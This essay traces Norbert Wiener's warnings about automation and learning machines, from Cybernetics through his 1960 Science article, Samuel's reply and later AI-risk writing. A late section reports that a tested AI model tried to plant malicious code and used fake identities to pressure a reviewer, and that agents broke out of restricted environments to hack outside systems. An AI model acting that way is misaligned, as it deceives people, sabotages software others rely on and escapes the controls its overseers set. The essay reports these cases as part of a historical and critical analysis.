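Wiener says the makers of cybernetics cannot suppress it, because the new techniques "belong to the age". If they tried, they would only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, also opposed suppression, but for a different reason. Time's *Expiation* reports that he would not have scientists close their Pandora's box even if they could, since it held treasures as well as evils. Wiener agreed that there were benefits, but he argued that suppression would not work.

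The *Fortune* article, Ford's new department and General Electric's requests all suggest that Wiener was right that automatic factories were coming with or without him. But his silence might still have affected when they came. He thought that the date depended on effort, and that a war could cut ten or twenty years to two. By the same reasoning, if enough skilled people refused to help, they could delay the factories and give the unions time they badly needed to prepare.

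He also had little reason to assume that the worst engineers would be the ones to carry on. Brown and Leaver had reached the same ideas independently, and although they were selling them to managers, they too worried about the displaced workers. In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), Doug Hill reads the sentence as an admission that irresponsible and venal engineers would be among those who inherited the new techniques. Wiener had said only that suppression would put the subject into their hands. Hill himself thinks technology can go wrong even with responsible engineers, because nobody can fully predict how it will interact with the world. If so, keeping good people in the field helps less than Wiener hoped.

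The argument also fits awkwardly with his refusals. If someone worse will do the work anyway, Wiener could have given the missile researcher his report, which he admitted the man could get elsewhere. He could also have advised General Electric, since a replacement would probably care less about its workers. He gave Reuther his reason for refusing the company: "I do not wish personally to be responsible for any such state of affairs." That reason concerns his own part in the harm, not whether the harm will happen. A person can consistently decline to take part, expect the work to go ahead anyway, and warn the public about it. Giving a report to a man who is building missiles also differs from publishing a science that can help people walk.

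That answers most of the objection, but *Cybernetics* also set out the principles of the anti-aircraft predictor, so any missile engineer could buy the book and read some of what Wiener had refused to send. Triclot calls Wiener's position "very difficult, if not contradictory", and says he went from withholding his work to publicizing it as much as possible. The dates do not show such a clear change. Wiener wrote in 1947 that suppression was not even an option, yet in 1949 he offered to help Reuther suppress the same ideas, in a letter that also explained why this would probably fail.

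### "A very slight hope"

So the makers of cybernetics could only make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading, and limit their own efforts to fields such as physiology and psychology, which Wiener thought "most remote from war and exploitation".

Some of his physiology was certainly remote from war and had no obvious use in weapons. He and Rosenblueth were studying clonus, a rhythmic contraction of the muscles. They calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second, using a method engineers had developed to find how fast a badly adjusted control system swings back and forth. The rates they observed were mostly between 12 and 17 a second. For long-term support they turned to a civilian funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, where one of the two officials they dealt with was Warren Weaver, who had supervised the predictor during the war.

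Psychology was less remote from war. Wiener's interest in how people control machines had come from gunnery, and ideas from psychology could be applied to gunnery in turn. Earlier in the introduction, he describes visiting a laboratory in Cambridge, England, that studied the human element in control processes, which a designer of gunsights needs to understand. He also praises a device by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch that would let blind people read print by ear. It had to recognize a letter whatever its size, and a missile that recognized its target by shape would need the same ability. Wiener wrote only that these fields were the "most remote", which is fair in comparison with designing missiles, but someone working in them still could not be sure of doing no harm.

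Wiener adds in brackets that power is always concentrated "in the hands of the most unscrupulous". He gives no argument for this. Unscrupulous people have an advantage in a struggle for power because they will use means that others reject, but elections, courts and rival institutions exist partly to offset that advantage. If the claim were true without exception, his own plans would make little sense. Unscrupulous people would also take over any union strong enough to control the automatic factory, and a well-informed public could do nothing to restrain them. Two years later he made a more believable claim when he told Reuther that he knew of no group that was both honest enough and strong enough.

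Wiener sets this concentration of power against the possibility that cybernetics will lead to a better understanding of people and society, and that this good will arrive first and outweigh the harm. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to work on social problems for this reason. He had turned them down because his methods needed long records made under steady conditions, which are not available for society. For example, figures for the steel industry before the Bessemer process, a cheap way of making steel, reveal little about the industry after it. A similar shortage of data had hampered the predictor. Wiener calls the chance that understanding will outweigh the harm "a very slight hope". That hope concerns the same social science that, four pages earlier, he had said he did not expect to progress enough to cure society's "present diseases".

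## How the warning was restated and cited, 1949–2026

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener worried mostly about who would control the new machines. By 1949 he also worried that even well-meaning people would give the machines the wrong instructions.

### "What we ask them to do"

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked Wiener for an article on what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markel was dissatisfied with the first draft, and Wiener rewrote it. In August another editor asked for the first draft again, hoping to combine the two, but Wiener was traveling in Mexico and his copy was in his office at MIT. He dropped the article rather than trouble several people to find the draft. *M.I.T. Scholar's 1949 Essay on Machine Age Is Found* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the independent scholar Anders Fernstedt came across the second draft in the MIT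 archives in December 2012. The *Times* printed excerpts the following May.

*The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) again describes the automatic factory and predicts "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners go on valuing people as they already did. Wiener also adds a new warning that the machines "will do what we ask them to do", which may not be what we ought to ask. In his example, W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Nobody in the story is unscrupulous, and the father gets exactly what he asked for. That same summer, Wiener was offering to help put a union in charge of the automatic factory, but an honest union could make the same kind of mistake.

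In the essay, Wiener also warned about machines that learn. If programmers let a machine revise its own instructions based on its results, he wrote, any independence they gave it would be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He treated this and the monkey's paw as parts of one danger, but they are different problems, because the paw does harm by obeying too literally.

While the essay lay in an archive, the public got Wiener's views on machines and society mainly from his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He still feared misuse, and Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes a passage from the book about machines that are "helpless by themselves" but that a person or group may use "to increase their control over the rest of the race". In the same book, Wiener expected "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive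 factory labour. He thought farm workers were safer for a while, because crops, ground and weather vary so much.

Newspapers made this sound more dramatic. In August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* opened a story (reprinted on the blog Afflictor) by announcing that robots would ruin the United States if Russia did not. Wiener had told the paper that robots and Russia might prove unwitting allies in bringing on a "decade or more of ruin and despair". He was presumably thinking of the wartime rush to automate that he had described to Walter Reuther. The United States went to war in Korea that summer, but the 1950s were prosperous.

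### The 1960 article

Wiener set out the newer danger most fully in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program on an IBM computer that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

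The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted features of the resulting position, such as pieces and mobility. It then used the record of past games to find weights that better matched the games it had won. Suppose it has to choose between position A, where it is one piece ahead but has two fewer moves available than its opponent, and position B, where the pieces are level and it has three more moves. With a weight of 6 for a piece and 1 for a move, A scores 6 − 2 = 4 and B scores 3, so the program plays for A. If the record of games leads it to lower the weight of a piece to 4, A scores only 2 and the program plays for B. The programmer chose the features and the method of adjusting the weights, but did not choose B.

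Wiener next argued that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but it could finish its task long before they did. He explained the danger in terms of feedback, since a person supervising a machine cannot correct it if information about its results comes too late. He compared this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. So a switch that stops the machine is not enough. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can stop production at any time, but may still go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have.

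He then considered letting a learning machine decide when to fire the weapons in a "push-button war". Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and might then sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

For example, suppose the game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and deducts nothing for the player's own lost cities. A plan that destroys sixty bases and loses thirty cities scores 60, and one that destroys forty bases and loses no cities scores 40, so the machine will choose the first. If the designers deduct even one point per lost city, the scores become 30 and 40, and it will choose the second. The correction is easy once somebody thinks of it, but designers have to think of every such omission beforehand, and they have no real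 war to check the scoring against.

In 1947 Wiener had used the bomb to convey how much automatic control might matter, but in 1960 he was writing about a machine that would fire it. He had earlier compared machines with slaves to make a point about wages. Now he pointed out that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In *Cybernetics* he had used Samuel Butler's prophecy of machines dominating people to stand for economic competition, but in 1960 he meant it almost literally.

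The article's best-known advice, near the end, is that anyone who starts a machine that acts too fast to interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. In 1961 Wiener gave much the same warning in a new chapter on learning machines for the second edition of *Cybernetics*. That edition contains both the 1947 passage and the later worry about purposes, which makes it easy for readers to treat the two as one warning.

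Wiener did not become steadily gloomier. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on Wiener's earlier paper of the same title and calls it level-headed, because Wiener saw no great harm in computers as long as people kept their primacy over the means of production. In 1964, the year he died, Wiener was still addressing both dangers. He wrote in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural. When an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he agreed that they might, but called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He meant that people were too dazzled by the word "machine" to work out what to leave to machines and what to keep for themselves.

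### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and "it does not possess a will" (passage quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel thought that believing anything else meant believing in magic or denying that people have wills.

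Samuel has a good case about his own program. In the example above, the preference for B follows from the method of adjusting the weights and the record of past games, so there is no need to suppose that the program wants anything. His argument also weakens Wiener's talk of defiance and clever slaves. But it doesn't help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machine has no will and follows its programmer's stated purpose perfectly. The war-game machine sacrifices its own cities to serve a "subsidiary intention" in exactly Samuel's sense. One can therefore accept everything he wrote about wills and still worry about machines that follow their instructions literally.

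Samuel also insisted that a machine could do nothing until someone had instructed it "as to how to proceed". That claim no longer holds. Engineers now build AI systems that learn how to proceed from enormous numbers of examples and from trial and error, and they cannot explain exactly how these systems work.

### Who quotes the passage

Historians of computer ethics have mostly quoted the sentence about Nagasaki, while political writers have been more interested in the pages on labour and the sentence about Belsen and Hiroshima.

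Some critical theorists have examined the moral conflict behind the passage across Wiener's whole career. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in a chapter that Schultz (1999) posted to the Nettime mailing list, contrasts Wiener's belief in the free and rational individual with his use of cybernetics to make more effective killing machines. Her account of this tension is fair, but her statement that he refused military research from the end of the war onward is too simple, because he still did occasional consulting.

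In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Terrell Ward Bynum, a philosopher of information ethics, treats Wiener as the founder of that field, which studies moral questions raised by computers and communications. He opens the essay with the Nagasaki sentence, which he takes as evidence of Wiener's foresight, then quotes Wiener's lines on the devaluing of the human brain and on a society with values other than buying and selling. He leaves out the part in between, where Wiener limits the prediction to routine decisions and foresees an average person with nothing to sell. The omission makes Wiener's prediction sound more sweeping, and his outlook more hopeful, than they were.

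Bynum bases the claim that Wiener founded the field mainly on *The Human Use of Human Beings*, from which he draws principles of freedom, equality and benevolence, and a fourth limiting what the state may compel people to do. He admits that many of the book's discussions are "casual and incomplete". The claim holds if founding a field means being the first to work on its questions, but is weaker if it means that others learned the subject from Wiener. By Bynum's own account, Walter Maner arrived at "computer ethics" in the mid-1970s by noticing, while teaching medical ethics, that computers often made moral problems worse. Bynum says only that James Moor's influential 1985 article, on the policy gaps computers create, is "similar" to Wiener's approach.

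Müller quotes the Nagasaki sentence for a narrower purpose, to show that Wiener "had warned of AI even before the term was coined", and refers readers to Bynum. Wiener had computing machines in mind, but the sentence is about automatic control and mentions good as well as evil, so it is only partly a warning. Müller adds that the atomic bomb was a starting point for Wiener's critical view of technology. The quotation suggests otherwise, since Wiener says the thought came to him long before the bomb. Müller's remark better fits the account in Wiener's memoir.

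*The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a reprint on the left-wing site Radical Notes, includes the sentence about Belsen and Hiroshima in full and in context, straight after Wiener's remarks on union officials. In this order, Wiener's discomfort seems to come partly from having found no workers' organization ready to act. David Noble had made similar use of Wiener in 1995 by reprinting the letter to Reuther, while Doug Hill's 2017 essay was more concerned with engineers than workers. Nemenyi (2023), in *Radical Philosophy*, finds in Wiener's cybernetics as a whole the richest account since the 1920s of the robot as a matter of power rather than a failed imitation of a person.

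### Wiener in writing on AI risk

People who worry about AI escaping human control usually cite the 1960 article. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes the war game and the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him. The post remarks on how closely these match the forum's own discussions. They do match, because Wiener was describing machines that pursue a badly chosen goal.

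Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* mistakenly reads that concern back into the 1948 book. It credits *Cybernetics* with "a number of dystopian predictions about AI" and groups them with the 1949 essay and the 1960 article. The book's introduction does contain dark predictions, but they are about wages, jobs and unscrupulous people holding power.

For the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), its editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked twenty-five scientists and other thinkers to consider AI in the light of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took his chapter's title from the 1960 article's phrase about the purpose put into the machine. The bomb and the camp play no real part in the collection's use of Wiener.

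The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote the essay in the collection that is most sceptical of such dangers. He admires Wiener for helping to show that information, computation and feedback can explain knowledge and purpose, with no need for a soul. But he thinks prophets of technology pay too little attention to ideas and institutions. He thinks people's freedom depends much more on a country's laws and norms than on the power of its machines. This is a good answer to Wiener's 1947 remark about power and the unscrupulous.

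Pinker also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would seek power. Intelligence, he argues, is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Samuel and he agree on this, but Pinker goes further and disputes the monkey's paw scenario too. In his view, such a disaster would require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would also have to be brilliant at achieving its goals but too stupid to understand what people had meant.

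Pinker's point about engineers has some force, since testing is how most machines become safe, but his point about the machine is weaker. A system can understand what people want and still do something else if its training rewarded that. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the person reviewing it. Doing that takes a fairly good understanding of people. It happened during a test, as Pinker would point out, but Garton Ash also reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have broken out of their restricted environments and hacked into outside systems.

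### Hiroshima as an analogy in 2026

The comparison of AI with nuclear weapons became common in 2023, mostly without citing Wiener. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, leading researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a counterpart to the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objected that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

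In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, used Hiroshima to argue for international rules on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* that she wrote that nuclear agreements came only after the world had seen what the bomb could do, and that governments must not wait for AI's equivalent. The order is right, but the agreements took much longer than this suggests. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, twenty-three years after the bombing.

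Garton Ash is more pessimistic than Cooper, and fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not bring humankind together. A few states kept tight control over nuclear weapons development, whereas with AI, companies are competing for profit and the United States and China are competing for power. The historian Ferguson (2026) also describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. A handful of companies should in principle be easier to regulate than the thousands of manufacturers who could supply parts for Wiener's automatic factory, but neither government wants to hold back its own companies while the other's go ahead.

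Cooper and Garton Ash use Hiroshima to stand for a future catastrophe that might shock governments into acting, but Wiener was referring to the bombing itself, in which a government deliberately used a weapon that worked as its makers intended. He saw this as the kind of misuse he had feared in 1947. An AI agent that hacks into outside systems while pursuing its assigned goal is closer to his bottle factory example than to Hiroshima.

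*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, comes closest to Wiener's concerns. It argues that the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, shows that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. Wiener had argued much the same in his *Atlantic* letter.

Wiener's sentence about Belsen and Hiroshima is almost absent from the current debate. Cooper argues from the history of nuclear agreements and Garton Ash calls Hiroshima "the most obvious historical analogy", but neither names Wiener. Writers who do name him mostly do so for other reasons. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, used his remark that the automated machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour to introduce the loss of jobs to AI. Xuenan Cao did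 connect him with Hiroshima in 2025, but to criticize the publication of his wartime report.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Wiener only as a rival. According to Bender, John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly to distance their project from cybernetics. That may be one reason later AI researchers did not think of *Cybernetics* as part of their field's history. A simpler reason for not citing Wiener is that everyone already knows about Hiroshima and can mention it without him.
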